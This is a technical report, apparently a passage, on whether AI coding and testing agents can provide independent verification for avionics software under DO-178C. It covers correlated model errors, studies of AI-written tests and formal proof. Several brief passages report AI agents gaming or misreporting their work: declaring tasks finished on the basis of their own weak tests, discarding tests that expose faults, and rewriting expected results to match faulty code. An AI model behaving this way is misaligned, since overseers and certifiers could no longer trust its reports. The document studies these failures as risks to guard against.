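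Most of these failures came from one geometry mistake. Two of the launch conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs computed the circle that passes through all three points. If the points form a long, flat triangle, that circle is much larger than the smallest one that contains them, so the program can report that they don't fit when they do. The mistake appeared in all three programming languages and in several agent systems. A testing agent that made the same mistake would record "does not fit" as the expected result.

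When a randomly chosen faulty program was paired at random with one of the other 47 programs, the two failed on exactly the same inputs about a quarter of the time. The figure is that low mainly because so many programs had no faults. These included all 11 admitted programs from OpenAI's Codex, so on this problem, comparison with a Codex program would have exposed every other agent's failures. However, the specification has been public for decades and may have been in the models' training data.

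Nogueira and colleagues used a wider range of tasks, 224 contest problems in five programming languages. They discarded programs that failed a few basic tests, let groups of the remaining programs vote, and compared the gain in reliability with the gain they would have seen if the programs had failed independently. Mixed groups of three achieved less than half the gain that independence would have given. Even the most reliable pair of models did no better than GPT-OSS, the best single model.

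Their programs failed together more often on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, which a tester especially needs to get right. Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 partly correct programs to find out why they failed. For one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same underlying fault. They relied on overall figures, such as a grid's dimensions, and ignored how the values in it were arranged. This partly helps testing, because two agents with the same misconception may still disagree about some inputs, and one disagreement is enough to make a test fail.

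Almeida and colleagues studied an arrangement closer to testing, in which a pair of programs fails only if both programs fail. They also had thousands of programs that people had written for the same problems before AI coding tools were common. The table gives the factor by which a second program reduced failures.

| Problem | One program fails on | Two human programs | Two AI programs | One of each | If independent |
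|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3n+1 | 1 input in 10,000 | 168 | 3,345 | 6,342 | 10,000 |
| Factovisors | 1 input in 100,000 | 212 | 119 | 407 | 100,000 |

The mixed pairs, with one program written by a person and one by a model, did best on both problems. Programs written by people and by models often failed on different inputs. In parts of the 3n+1 data, a mixed pair did better than it would have if its two programs had failed independently, which Littlewood and Miller had shown was theoretically possible. These large improvements in reliability could easily change, because when programs fail this rarely, a single type of fault can dominate the result.

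On the remaining problem, which asks for the prime factors of a factorial, programs written by models from many developers were much more likely than human-written ones to fail on nearly all the inputs. Almeida and colleagues suggest that the models missed details such as the exact output format. This kind of shared error matters most here because changing the model would not have removed it.

### Same model, same family, different developers

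The results so far mix three situations that an applicant needs to keep apart. In the table below, a correlation of 0 means errors are unrelated, and 1 means two models err on exactly the same questions. The figures from *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) come from 15 models that judged whether statements were true or false. A simple classifier read these judgements from the models' internal activity.

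| Measure | Same model twice | Same family | Different developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen: correlation of errors, mixed questions | | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen: correlation of errors, harder questions | | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Chen: correlation of errors, models of similar accuracy | 0.80 | | 0.42 |
| Gorbett and colleagues: correlation of errors | | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Ron and colleagues: pairs of faulty programs with identical failures | | 65% | 55% |
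| Nogueira and colleagues: share of the ideal gain from voting, three programs | 27% | | 44% |

Some of the categories are approximate. Ron and colleagues compared agent systems, most of which run one developer's models, and their "same family" pairs include one model writing in two languages. The last column for Nogueira and colleagues and Chen's 0.42 both cover any mixture of models, including mixtures from one developer.

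Replacing a model with any other model produces the largest drop. Also changing the developer has a smaller additional effect in every row that allows the comparison. An applicant who uses two different models from one family may therefore already have much of the benefit. However, models in a family often differ in size and accuracy, and a smaller model makes errors of its own.

Averages also hide large differences between pairs. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.12 between the errors of Claude and Gemini over 62 tasks, while a group of other models had correlations of about 0.90 with each other. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the correlation between Claude and Gemini was 0.74 on 568 forecasting questions. A pair that looks nearly independent on one kind of task can therefore be strongly correlated on another, and neither figure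 measures how the two models would interpret a landing-gear requirement.

### Whether better models share fewer errors

Goel and colleagues studied 130 models and found that the more capable ones had more similar errors, even though the study compared each model only with those of other developers. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions, so Goel and colleagues subtracted the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. They also counted two different wrong answers as a disagreement. Kim and colleagues likewise found that more capable models had more similar errors, and in their smaller dataset accuracy affected agreement more than having the same developer did.

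Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite for code. Stronger models had less in common with other models, apparently because weaker models share simple errors that stronger ones avoid. On one problem, for example, 254 programs used a method too slow for large inputs. Four models wrote 209 of them, and the strongest models wrote none.

The studies may disagree partly because they measured different things. Kim and colleagues measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, while Nogueira and colleagues measured whether two programs fail the same tests. Answer keys also contain mistakes, and when the key is wrong, two accurate models will both appear to err, which makes good models look more alike than they are. Goel and colleagues checked whether harder questions explained their trend and found only a slight effect.

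The evidence is more consistent on whether a model repeats its own mistakes. In the experiment by Nogueira and colleagues, programs written by the same stronger model still failed on much the same inputs, and their failures differed most from those of other models on edge cases. Stronger models make fewer mistakes, but a second session with the same model is no more likely to detect the ones that remain.

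### From correlation to escaped faults

Suppose the coding agent misreads 2% of requirements. If the testing agent repeats a misreading 2% of the time, 0.04% of requirements end up with faulty code and tests that approve it. If it repeats a misreading 60% of the time, 1.2% do. In a program with 5,000 low-level requirements, two faults would escape in the first case and 60 in the second. These figures are illustrative and assume that a tester who reads a requirement correctly also writes a test that exposes the fault. They also leave out any later review.

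The 60% that Kim and colleagues measured is how often two models give the same wrong answer *when both are wrong*. The 60% in this calculation is the chance that the tests are wrong in the same way *when the code is wrong*, which also depends on how often the second model gets the requirement right.

Gorbett and colleagues give the formula that connects the two agents' error rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, with the correlation ρ between their errors:

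P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)).

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the overlap added by correlation. When both error rates are 2%, the first term is only 0.04%, so correlation accounts for nearly all the escaped faults. At these error rates, a repeat rate of 60% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.59, between Chen's highest figure for one family and the figure for one model used twice.

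The next table applies the formula to invented pairs. The correlations of 0.80 and 0.46 are Chen's, and all the other inputs are assumptions. Another assumption is that two wrong readings are always the same. This is true for outputs with only two values, such as the gear warning, but it overstates the problem for other outputs.

| Pair of agents | Code misreads | Tests misread | Correlation | Both misread | Escaped faults in 5,000 requirements | Code's misreadings exposed |
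|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 2% | 2% | 0 | 0.04% | 2 | 98% |
| Same model twice | 2% | 2% | 0.80 | 1.61% | 80 | 20% |
| Another developer's model, equally accurate | 2% | 2% | 0.46 | 0.94% | 47 | 53% |
| Another developer's model, less accurate | 2% | 8% | 0.40 | 1.68% | 84 | 16% |
| Better model, used twice | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.80 | 0.40% | 20 | 20% |

A less accurate testing model can cancel the benefit of lower correlation. In the fourth row, the errors are half as correlated as in the second row, yet slightly more faults escape. The less accurate model would also write wrong tests for about 6% of the requirements where the code is right, and someone would have to investigate each failure.

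Gorbett and colleagues observed much the same trade-off in real models. Choosing the second model from another family reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. They attribute part of this result to two families that had only one model each, both less accurate than average. Without those families, choosing the second model from another family still lowered the share by at most about one percentage point.

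Apart from the independent pair, the last row of the table has the fewest escaped faults, although its tests expose only a fifth of the code's misreadings. An applicant who cares only about the finished program should therefore prefer a very accurate model used twice to two different, mediocre models. But the number of faults is low because the coding agent is accurate, and the tests contribute little. DO-178C calls for verification that would find errors, and an authority has no easy way to confirm that the coding agent's error rate is 0.5% rather than 2%.

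The formula also needs a correlation for the task at hand, but researchers measured theirs on questions that models often get wrong. A good model misreads few requirements. Those requirements may be unusually confusing, which would raise the correlation, or the errors may be random, which would lower it.

### Whether a second developer's model would count as dissimilar

In theory, an applicant could make a fair case for separate development under DO-330's FAQ D.7, because two competing AI companies employ different people and run separate projects.

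The applicant would struggle, however, to prove that two models' errors are independent. Two models trained on the same public code can share errors, much as two programs that use the same library can. Developers seldom disclose all their training data, and text-unicorn and Palmyra, which come from different companies with no announced connection, make almost identical errors. The supplier's name may not even identify the model, since an agent system such as OpenCode can run models from several developers.

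It is even harder to satisfy the rule's purpose, which is to keep one error from affecting both tools. Using a second developer's model protects against random slips and the peculiarities of one company's training, but much less against misconceptions in public text and code. Correlations between developers are around 0.4, so one error clearly can affect both models. A second developer's model would therefore not be enough by itself to provide dissimilarity as aviation uses the term, but it is a sensible precaution if it is about as accurate as the first.

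An applicant could try to show by measurement that two models are dissimilar. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) proposes a method that needs no answer key. It collects two models' answers to the same open-ended prompts and tests how much smaller a compression program makes them together than separately. Answers that compress well together have patterns in common. Among 38 models, pairs with less in common shared fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks, but the relationship was modest, with an average correlation of −0.22 after allowing for accuracy and similarity of meaning. Groups of five models chosen this way gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers by majority vote than groups of similar ability. The method could help an applicant shortlist a second model, but the relationship is too weak to support a claim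 of independence.

It would be more convincing to count the misreadings that both agents share on real requirements. If each agent had an error rate of 2% and their errors had a correlation of 0.46, a set of 1,000 requirements would contain about nine shared misreadings, enough to reveal the problem. The engineers could also read those nine to find out whether the wording or the models caused them.

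The pairs studied by Almeida and colleagues give more support for using a person than another model as the second author, if the aim is for the two authors to make different errors. But the human programmers in that study worked without AI, so a tester who asks an AI model what "not locked down" means and accepts the answer may lose much of that advantage.

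## Do tests written by an AI model catch the faults in code it wrote?

Tests written by an AI model catch some of the faults in AI-written code, but they miss most of the difficult ones. In the most direct experiment, models' tests caught about 25% of the faults when written from the task description alone and about 14% when the models had already seen the faulty code. Hiding the code from the testing agent therefore helps, but not when both agents misread the requirement.

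### A sensor check that passes every test

An invented requirement for an airspeed monitor shows what a shared misreading looks like in a full set of tests:

> The software shall sample both airspeed channels every 50 ms. It shall declare the sensor invalid when the channels differ by more than 5 knots for 200 ms.

The coding agent divides 200 by 50 and counts four consecutive samples:

```
if (fabs(speed_a - speed_b) > 5.0)
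    count = count + 1;
else
    count = 0;

invalid = (count >= 4);
```

The engineer who wrote the requirement meant five samples. If the first sample comes at 0 ms, the fourth comes at 150 ms and the fifth at 200 ms. A gust that disturbs one channel for 160 ms could therefore make this program reject a healthy sensor.

The testing agent belongs to the same model family and has not seen the code, but it also divides 200 by 50. It writes four tests:

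| Test | Difference between the channels | Tester expects | Program gives | Intended result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 knots for three samples, then 0 | Valid | Valid | Valid |
| 2 | 6 knots for four samples | Invalid at the fourth | Invalid at the fourth | **Valid at the fourth** |
| 3 | Exactly 5 knots for ten samples | Valid | Valid | Valid |
| 4 | 6 knots for three samples, 0 for one, 6 for three | Valid | Valid | Valid |

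All four tests pass. They execute every statement and make each condition both true and false, which satisfies MC/DC because each decision has only one condition. A reviewer would probably also like them because they test the boundary at exactly 5 knots and check that the count restarts once the channels agree.

Now suppose a tester reads "for 200 ms" as the time between the first and last samples. This tester's version of test 2 expects the sensor to be valid at the fourth sample and invalid at the fifth, so the program fails it. The failure doesn't show which reading is right, and the tester could easily be wrong. But someone has to investigate, and would naturally ask the requirement's author, who says it meant five samples and changes the wording to "for five consecutive samples".

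Reading the requirement differently from the coder helps only if the tester picks an input for which the two readings give different results. If the tests use only a 50 ms disagreement and a one-second disagreement, both readings give the same results and every test passes. A testing agent can miss a fault by choosing weak inputs or by expecting the wrong output. It can get that wrong output from the code, if it has seen the code, or from its own misreading of the requirement.

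### Copying the expected result from the code

In *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?*, Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2024) studied whether a model's expected results, called test oracles, follow what a program should do or what it actually does. They gave four models correct and deliberately broken code from 24 Java projects, and the models mostly followed the actual behaviour. Descriptive names in the tests improved the models' performance by up to 15%, presumably because a name such as `persistence_time` hints at what the programmer intended.

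In *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had eleven models write tests for 470 short programming tasks. A test counted as accurate if a correct program passed it. When the models had the task description and a correct program, 73.9% of their tests were accurate. With the description and an incorrect program, accuracy fell to 47.1%. With the description alone, it averaged about 72%, so hiding the code barely reduced accuracy even when the code was correct. Hiding correct code did reduce the share of a separate set of faults that the tests caught, from about 47% to 41%.

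In the same study, replacing a correct program with an incorrect one lowered accuracy by 17 percentage points on average when the programs came from elsewhere, but by only 8.5 points when the testing model had written them. The smaller drop may mean that models are less easily misled by their own mistakes, which would be reassuring for a model that tests its own code. Or a model that has misunderstood a task may write much the same wrong tests whether or not it sees its misunderstanding in code. The results varied widely between models and don't settle which explanation is right.

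The design of some test-writing tools makes their tests more likely to copy the code's faults. Mathews and Nagappan (2024), in *Design choices made by LLM-based test generators prevent them from finding bugs*, examined tools, including CoverAgent and CoverUp, that aim to produce passing tests. If the code is faulty, such a tool can discard the test that reveals the fault and keep one that confirms it. In a DO-178C project, the discarded test could be the only sign of a misread requirement, so the applicant would need a record of every test the tool wrote, including those it discarded.

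Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, followed AI-written tests over time. They planted faults in 145 past changes to three Python projects (SciPy, Qiskit and pandas), keeping only those that the projects' own tests missed. They gave a model the code before the change, the faulty code after it and the difference between them. The model then wrote tests for the changed lines and had up to six turns to make each one pass.

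Between 8% and 17% of the tests enforced the fault, meaning that the faulty program passed them and the correct one failed. Only 2.4% to 4.8% revealed the fault. After several changes to the projects, 83% to 91% of the fault-enforcing tests still passed only on faulty code. An engineer who corrects such a fault will see a test fail and may conclude that the correction is wrong.

Structural coverage analysis could create the same problem for an applicant. If the tests leave a line unexercised, the quickest remedy is to show the line to the testing agent and ask for a test that reaches it. This resembles the task Charoosaei and colleagues set, and it means the agent sees the code while deciding what result to expect. It would be safer to tell the agent which requirement needs another test without showing it the line. If no requirement explains the line, the problem is in the code or the requirements,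 and a new test would only conceal it.

### What hiding the code achieves

*On the risk of coding before testing* isolates the effect of seeing the code. Five models from four developers wrote ten programs for each task in three sets of Python problems. The researchers kept programs that ran but gave wrong answers, unless they failed more than half of the reference tests, and used the hardest remaining fault for each task. The models then wrote tests under different conditions. A test counted as detecting the fault only if it failed on the faulty program and passed on a correct one.

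The 25% figure comes from sessions in which the model had only the task description. For the 14% figure, the researchers placed the faulty program earlier in the same conversation, as though the model had just written it. Every model did 8 to 18 percentage points worse in that condition.

Tests based on both the code and a good description caught only 1.9 percentage points more faults than tests based on the code alone, which suggests that the models largely ignored the description once they had a program to read. Asking them to summarize the code first, reason step by step or check their own tests did not close the gap with tests based on the description alone. When asked to check its tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote nearly twice as many tests as it did from the description alone, but they caught fewer faults.

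Hiding the code seems to help because it leads to better expected results. Tests written from the description often triggered fewer faults (fewer of their inputs made the faulty and correct programs behave differently), but they still detected more because they were more likely to expect the right output. In the sensor example, an agent that has read `count >= 4` may well choose four samples, the input that exposes the fault, but then record the program's own output as the expected result.

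Hiding the code helped even when the descriptions were deliberately vague or incomplete. On one set of problems, tests written from three weakened versions of the descriptions alone caught 11 to 14 percentage points more faults than tests written from the original descriptions and the code. An applicant therefore shouldn't show the agent the code to make up for a poorly worded requirement.

Hiding the code may also encourage a testing agent to ask questions. Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, had Claude Sonnet 5.5 write three small web-style services and their tests. Fresh sessions of the same model then wrote tests from the specification, with or without access to the code. The researchers deliberately left five points open in one service's specification. Sessions that began with only the specification asked about two of them in most runs, such as whether an identifier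 for a payment request could be empty. Sessions that had the code from the start never asked about either point, and the code already contained an answer to both.

This partly answers the worry that a second agent, unlike a second engineer, would settle on an interpretation without asking. But the evidence comes from one specification and five runs per condition. GPT-5.5, a verifier from another developer, didn't flag either point, even though it also started from the specification alone.

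### When both agents misread the requirement

In *On the risk of coding before testing*, about three quarters of the faults escaped testers that had never seen the code. Some escaped because no test used an input that would expose the fault, and others because the tester expected the wrong output. The published averages don't show how many of these wrong expected outputs matched the faulty program's output, which is the dangerous case in the sensor example.

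Wrong expected results are common even when the model has no code to copy. Huang and colleagues found that, among the incorrect tests GPT-4 wrote from task descriptions alone, 99.3% had a wrong expected result and 0.7% had an invalid input. Most such errors make correct code fail the test. They hide a fault only when the code is wrong in the same way.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation*, found signs of this overlap. They collected 1,840 contest problems, with an average of 37 wrong programs submitted by people for each. Three models wrote 50 tests per problem from its description. The tests often caught fewer than 60% of the wrong programs, and they caught all of them for fewer than one problem in ten. Programs written by AI models passed the model-written tests easily, and where official tests existed, they scored much higher on the model-written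 tests than on the official ones. Ma and colleagues attribute this to blind spots that the programs and tests share. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the detection rates are weak evidence about current models.

Ma and colleagues also explain why writing more tests has limited value. If each test has a probability *p* of catching a fault, and ρ is the average correlation between the tests' successes, then *n* tests are worth only about

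n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. The chance that at least one test catches the fault is then roughly 1 − (1 − *p*) raised to the power n_eff. Suppose that *p* and ρ are both 0.1. Fifty independent tests would catch the fault 99.5% of the time, but fifty correlated tests are worth about 8.5 independent ones and catch it 59% of the time. A thousand correlated tests catch it 65% of the time, and no number of them would do noticeably better. For the sensor, a thousand tests from an agent that believes in four samples would all confirm four samples.

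Tests are even weaker evidence that code is correct when the same agent wrote both. According to *TDD-Agent* (2026), most of that agent's failures were programs that passed its own tests but failed tests it had never seen. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, observed the same behaviour in ten agents, including ones based on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The agents worked through series of 20 programming requests and reported each request finished based on their own tests, but those tests barely reduced the chance of an undetected mistake.

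Cuadron and Gupta also studied test suites that agents wrote from the specification alone. The suites rejected between 13% and 84% of the wrong programs, but they accepted correct, human-written code in only 30% to 56% of cases. This makes the rejection rates for wrong programs hard to interpret, because a suite that rejects half of all correct programs will also reject many wrong ones for reasons unrelated to their faults. In a certification project, each false alarm would take up an engineer's time, and after dozens of them the engineer might mistake a genuine failure for another false alarm.

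An applicant would therefore need a disciplined way to sort test failures. *TestSuiteBench* (2026), a benchmark of agents that write test suites from specifications, separates tests that misread the specification from failures caused by a vague or misleading specification and from crashes in the test setup. In the sensor example, the test failed because the requirement was vague, so the remedy is to rewrite the requirement. An agent told to make all the tests pass might instead change the expected result to match the code.

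A mistaken note in both agents' instructions, like the earlier one about locked wheels, can also affect which inputs the tester tries. *Verification Trap* (2026) added a false statement to programming tasks, such as that the input list was already sorted. Models given that statement wrote fewer tests with unsorted lists, which would expose a program that relied on it.

### The same model or another as tester

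Two 2026 experiments directly compared tests written by a model from the same developer as the coding model with tests written by another developer's model. Neither found that the other developer's model caught more faults, although in theory it should, because models from different developers make somewhat different mistakes.

*Accepted but Wrong* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied programs that needed repair after an update to Python, Node.js or SQLite. In the main experiments, AI models chose repairs from a menu of code fragments. In separate sessions, models proposed test inputs, and the original program running on the old software supplied the expected outputs. In a comparison across four model families on 21 tasks, tests from the model that made the repair missed 16.1% of wrong repairs, and tests from a different model missed 18.7%. The strongest model wrote the best tests regardless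 of which model had made the repair.

The comparison covers only the choice of inputs. The expected outputs came from the original program, so a tester's misreading could not make them wrong. An applicant could do the same when replacing an old program whose behaviour is known to be right, but not when implementing a new requirement.

The choice of input mattered far more than who the tester was. With typical inputs alone, the tests let through 41% of all the possible wrong repairs. Adding one input that a researcher had written from the release note cut this to 6.5%, and adding three from a model that had seen neither the repairs nor the hidden tests cut it to 7%. The model was worse at judging outputs than at choosing inputs. When Chen and colleagues kept only the inputs for which the model judged that the old output was still required, the figure rose to 15.7%, because the model had wrongly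 rejected some inputs that exposed faults.

In a further experiment, the models wrote complete programs. The researcher's extra input reduced the share of wrong programs that went undetected from 52% to 11% for gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, but only from 71% to 48% for the stronger GPT-5.6-luna. The stronger model made few mistakes, but they were harder to catch, as one would expect if better models mainly eliminate the easy errors.

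Sion and April compared testers on 46 faults that they or other models had deliberately placed in the three services. In this comparison, each verifier first wrote tests from the specification and then added more after seeing the code:

| Who wrote the tests | Faults caught |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, in the session that wrote the code | 85.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, in a new session | 95.4% |
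| GPT-5.5, in a new session | 85.1% |

The new session clearly helped, but switching to another developer's model did not. However, the experiment compared only one pair of models, so GPT-5.5 may have been the weaker tester, and it processed about half as much text per run. Above all, Claude's code was correct in every run, so there was no misreading for the two sessions to share. Its original tests missed planted faults because they didn't exercise some behaviour that the code implemented correctly.

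These results support using a new session and choosing a capable tester. They don't show that one model family is enough for independence, because neither comparison tested whether a second model would expect a different output when the first had misread a requirement.

### What test scores leave out

The experiments measure test strength in different ways, and the faulty sensor program shows how much a score can conceal.

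| Measure | What it counts | Result for the sensor tests | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural coverage | Code that the tests exercise | 100% | Wrong expected results |
| Mutation score | Deliberate changes to the code that make a test fail | 100% for the changes below | Mistakes already in the code |
| Detection of real faults | Known faulty programs that fail a test | The fault escapes | Faults nobody has identified |

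In *On the risk of coding before testing*, coverage barely distinguished good tests from bad ones. Tests written from the description covered 95.7% to 99.2% of lines, depending on the model. Tests written in the conversation that contained the faulty code covered 95.2% to 98.8% but caught far fewer faults. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) also cautions that coverage measured on faulty code does not necessarily indicate whether the tests will detect the fault.

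Mutation testing is a stricter measure. A tool makes many small changes to a program, such as replacing `>` with `>=`, and runs the tests on each altered version, or mutant. The mutation score is the share of mutants on which at least one test fails, usually excluding mutants that behave exactly like the original. DO-178C does not require mutation testing, but it would reveal tests that run the code without checking much about the result.

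For the sensor program, a tool might change `> 5.0` to `>= 5.0`, which test 3 catches, or remove the line that resets the count, which test 4 catches. It might also change `count >= 4` to `count >= 3`, which test 1 catches. If it changes `count >= 4` to `count >= 5`, test 2 fails and the tool counts this as another success, even though that mutant is the program the requirement's author wanted.

Mutation testing uses the existing program as its standard of correct behaviour. Researchers can avoid this problem by starting from a program they know is correct, as Charoosaei and colleagues and Sion and April did, but an applicant with newly written code has no such program. Small artificial changes may also differ from the mistakes that models make, which is why Huang and colleagues preferred to collect incorrect programs that models had written.

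Some real faults are much harder to detect than others, so a detection rate depends on which ones the researchers select. In *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026), about 16% of the faults in model-written code were so obvious that more than 99% of the tests exposed them. The researchers kept only faults that fewer than a quarter of the tests detected. Selection probably also explains why older models appear to outperform newer ones. Huang and colleagues picked a faulty program at random for each task, and tests written from the description caught about 69% of the faults. *On the risk of coding before testing* used newer models but chose the hardest faults, and tests written from the description caught 25% of them.

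For an applicant, the lower figure is probably the better guide, because a coding agent will already have removed many of the obvious faults.

### Avionics code

None of these experiments used avionics software. Most involved short Python functions, contest problems or open-source libraries, in which the code takes an input and returns an answer. Flight software is usually written in C, C++ or Ada, runs in a repeating cycle and depends on what happened in earlier cycles, as the sensor check does.

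The closest study examined AI-written code but not AI-written tests. Umer (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models*, asked five free chatbots for C++ code to calculate checksums, which avionics systems use to detect corrupted data. The request specified full compliance with MISRA C++, a set of coding rules for critical systems. Although the programs were only 52 to 69 lines long, a checking tool found violations in all of them, from 13 in DeepSeek's, which did not compile, to 67 in Meta AI's.

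The study used one request and chatbots that are now old. It also concerns breaches of coding rules, for which an independent tester matters least because a conventional tool can find them. An independent tester matters more for requirements such as the sensor program's count of five samples, which no coding rule could reveal.

It isn't clear whether results from general-purpose software are too pessimistic or too optimistic for avionics. A good low-level requirement is more precise than most programming exercises, so agents may misread it less often, but it is also less likely than a well-known exercise to appear in a model's training data. Timing may be a particular weakness, since the models that wrote the game Snake repeatedly failed the requirements about timed events. Even a requirement with an exact number and unit can be ambiguous. "For 200 ms", for example, doesn't specify whether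 to count the samples or the gaps between them.

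## Can proof or deterministic checking replace an independent tester?

A formal proof can replace an independent tester for showing that code meets a specification written in mathematical notation, but it can't show that the specification matches what the requirement's author meant. If agents from one model family write both the code and the specification, they can misread the requirement the same way in both, and the proof will still be valid.

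### How a checked proof works

Engineers usually specify a function with a contract. Its precondition limits the inputs, and its postcondition fixes how the outputs depend on them. A correct postcondition for the gear warning is:

```
gear_warning == (low_approach && !(nose_locked && left_locked && right_locked))
```

A proof that the code meets this contract covers every combination of inputs, including those a tester wouldn't think to try. The faulty program can't be proved to meet the contract because it sounds the warning only if all three wheels are unlocked. When the nose wheel is locked and the main wheels are up, the contract requires a warning but the program gives none. Many proof tools would show the engineer that case as a counterexample.

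A proof can be very hard to find, but checking one is mechanical. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) argues that this makes writing proofs a good job for AI models. It "doesn't matter if they hallucinate nonsense", because a small, fixed program rejects any invalid proof and the agent has to try again. The same AI model could therefore write both the code and the proof, even in the same session. Correlated errors do no harm at this step, because a proof that relies on the coding agent's mistake fails the check.

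The applicant still has to make sure that the agent proved the right statement. In *Updates*, a blog on AI-written proofs, gasstationmanager (2026) warns newcomers to the proof language Lean not to trust a proof just because it compiles. The blogger keeps the statements in a separate directory and uses two tools to compare the finished proofs with them. The project described in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* also compared the proved theorem with the statement already in Lean's mathematical library. An applicant could likewise lock the contract so that the proving agent can't weaken it. But somebody has to write the gear contract from scratch, whereas mathematicians had long agreed on the statement of Fermat's theorem.

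### What DO-333 allows

DO-333, the formal methods supplement to DO-178C, defines a formal method as "a formal model combined with a formal analysis". A formal model has a mathematically defined meaning, and source code can be one if its language is precise enough. The analysis must be sound, meaning it never reports that a property holds when it doesn't. An AI model's review of code can't meet that condition, even if the model rarely makes mistakes.

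AdaCore's *The DO-178C/ED-12C Standards Suite*, a vendor's booklet, explains that almost every verification objective is a candidate for formal analysis. Among the objectives for the executable program, the exception is compatibility with the target computer, which still needs tests on the hardware. *Formal program verification in avionics certification* (Moy, 2017) gives a more detailed account for SPARK, AdaCore's proof technology for the Ada language, which Moy manages. The last column below is based on the objectives missing from his list.

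| Table | What SPARK proof can address | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| A-4, low-level requirements | Accuracy, consistency, verifiability, conformance to standards | Compliance with high-level requirements (A-4.1), accuracy of algorithms (A-4.7) |
| A-5, source code | Compliance with low-level requirements (A-5.1), data dependencies in the architecture, accuracy and consistency (A-5.6) | Other parts of the architecture |
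| A-6, executable program | Compliance and robustness with low-level requirements (A-6.3, A-6.4), given evidence about the compiler | Tests from high-level requirements, tests on the target computer |
| A-7, verification results | Part of the case that replaces structural coverage | Manual reviews |

At levels A and B, objectives A-5.1 and A-6.3 require independence, which DO-178C lets a tool provide. A qualified proof tool could therefore do much of the work that the two-agent arrangement gives to the testing agent. But the contract now serves as the low-level requirement. A-4.1 also requires independence at these levels, so someone other than the contract's author has to confirm that the contract complies with the high-level requirement.

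Moy writes that formal notation guarantees accurate requirements by making them precise and unambiguous, but a precise contract can still be wrong. A reviewer would catch a misread gear requirement under objective A-4.1, which Moy doesn't list. The slides *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools* apply formal analysis to A-4.1, using the mode logic of a flight guidance system. This works because the high-level requirements, such as "exactly one mode active", are also formal, but a person still has to turn an English sentence into a formula at some point.

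Structural coverage doesn't apply to proof, because a proof has no test inputs. Moy and Ledinot (2013), in *Testing or Formal Verification*, describe what DO-333 requires instead:

- **Full coverage of each requirement.** The applicant proves every requirement and justifies every assumption, such as the range of values a sensor can send.
- **A complete set of requirements.** The requirements specify an output for every input condition, and the input conditions for every output.
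- **No unintended data flow.** Outputs depend only on the inputs that the design allows.
- **No extraneous code.** The applicant looks for code that no requirement explains, using review or an analysis that isn't formal.

A gear contract containing the misreading would pass all four, because it specifies an output for all sixteen combinations of inputs, uses the right inputs and leaves no code unexplained.

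Most proofs are about source code, so the applicant must also show that the compiler preserved the proved properties in the machine code. Moy suggests compiling the contracts into the program as runtime checks, running the integration tests with and without them, and comparing the outputs. The tests then provide evidence about the compiler as well as the program.

#### Experience at Airbus and Dassault

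Airbus has replaced some unit tests with "unit proof" for parts of the critical software on the A380, A350 and A400M. Engineers write the low-level requirements as contracts during design and then write the C code. A tool then tries to prove that each function meets its contract. Airbus keeps its high-level requirements in ordinary language and tests against them, including for timing and hardware behaviour. Moy and Ledinot report that unit proof takes less effort overall than unit testing, mainly because engineers can easily repeat the proofs when the software changes.

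Dassault Aviation experimented with using proof to verify the robustness of flight control software on its Falcon jets. Its engineers had a few hundred assertions to prove, most about ranges of values. A tool that calculates with ranges proved about 85% of them, and theorem provers handled the rest.

These precedents involve few companies. Airbus began using unit proof under DO-178B as an alternative method, which required the authorities' agreement. Moy wrote in February 2017 that no certification project had yet acknowledged using DO-333, and attributed this to a lack of consensus about how to apply it. In 2020, the Forum for Aeronautical Software was still explaining which objectives cover the use of formal methods on the executable program, in *FTP1037 Formal Methods Objectives for Executable Object Code*.

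### Qualifying the checker

The applicant relies on the checker's verdict, so the checker needs qualification at TQL-5 or TQL-4, depending on the credit claimed. The agent that writes the proof needs no qualification because the checker verifies its output.

Engineers divided the work this way for conventional tools before AI models could write useful proofs. Kind 2 is a model checker, a program that explores the states a system can reach. Kind 2's *Proof Certificates* explains that such tools are complex enough to contain errors, so Kind 2 issues a certificate with its safety claims that a trusted checker can validate. In a project for NASA, Wagner, Cofer and colleagues investigated qualifying the certificate checker instead of Kind 2 (*Formal Methods Tool Qualification*, 2017). Wagner and Mebsout concluded from a case study that this is feasible (*Qualification of a Model Checker for Avionics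 Software Verification*).

An AI prover could take Kind 2's place. Like Kind 2, it is too complicated to trust, but a simple program can check its output. Pairing the prover with such a checker fits DO-330's criteria for dissimilar tools much better than using two sessions of one AI model, because different people developed the checker and it applies fixed rules of logic instead of interpreting English.

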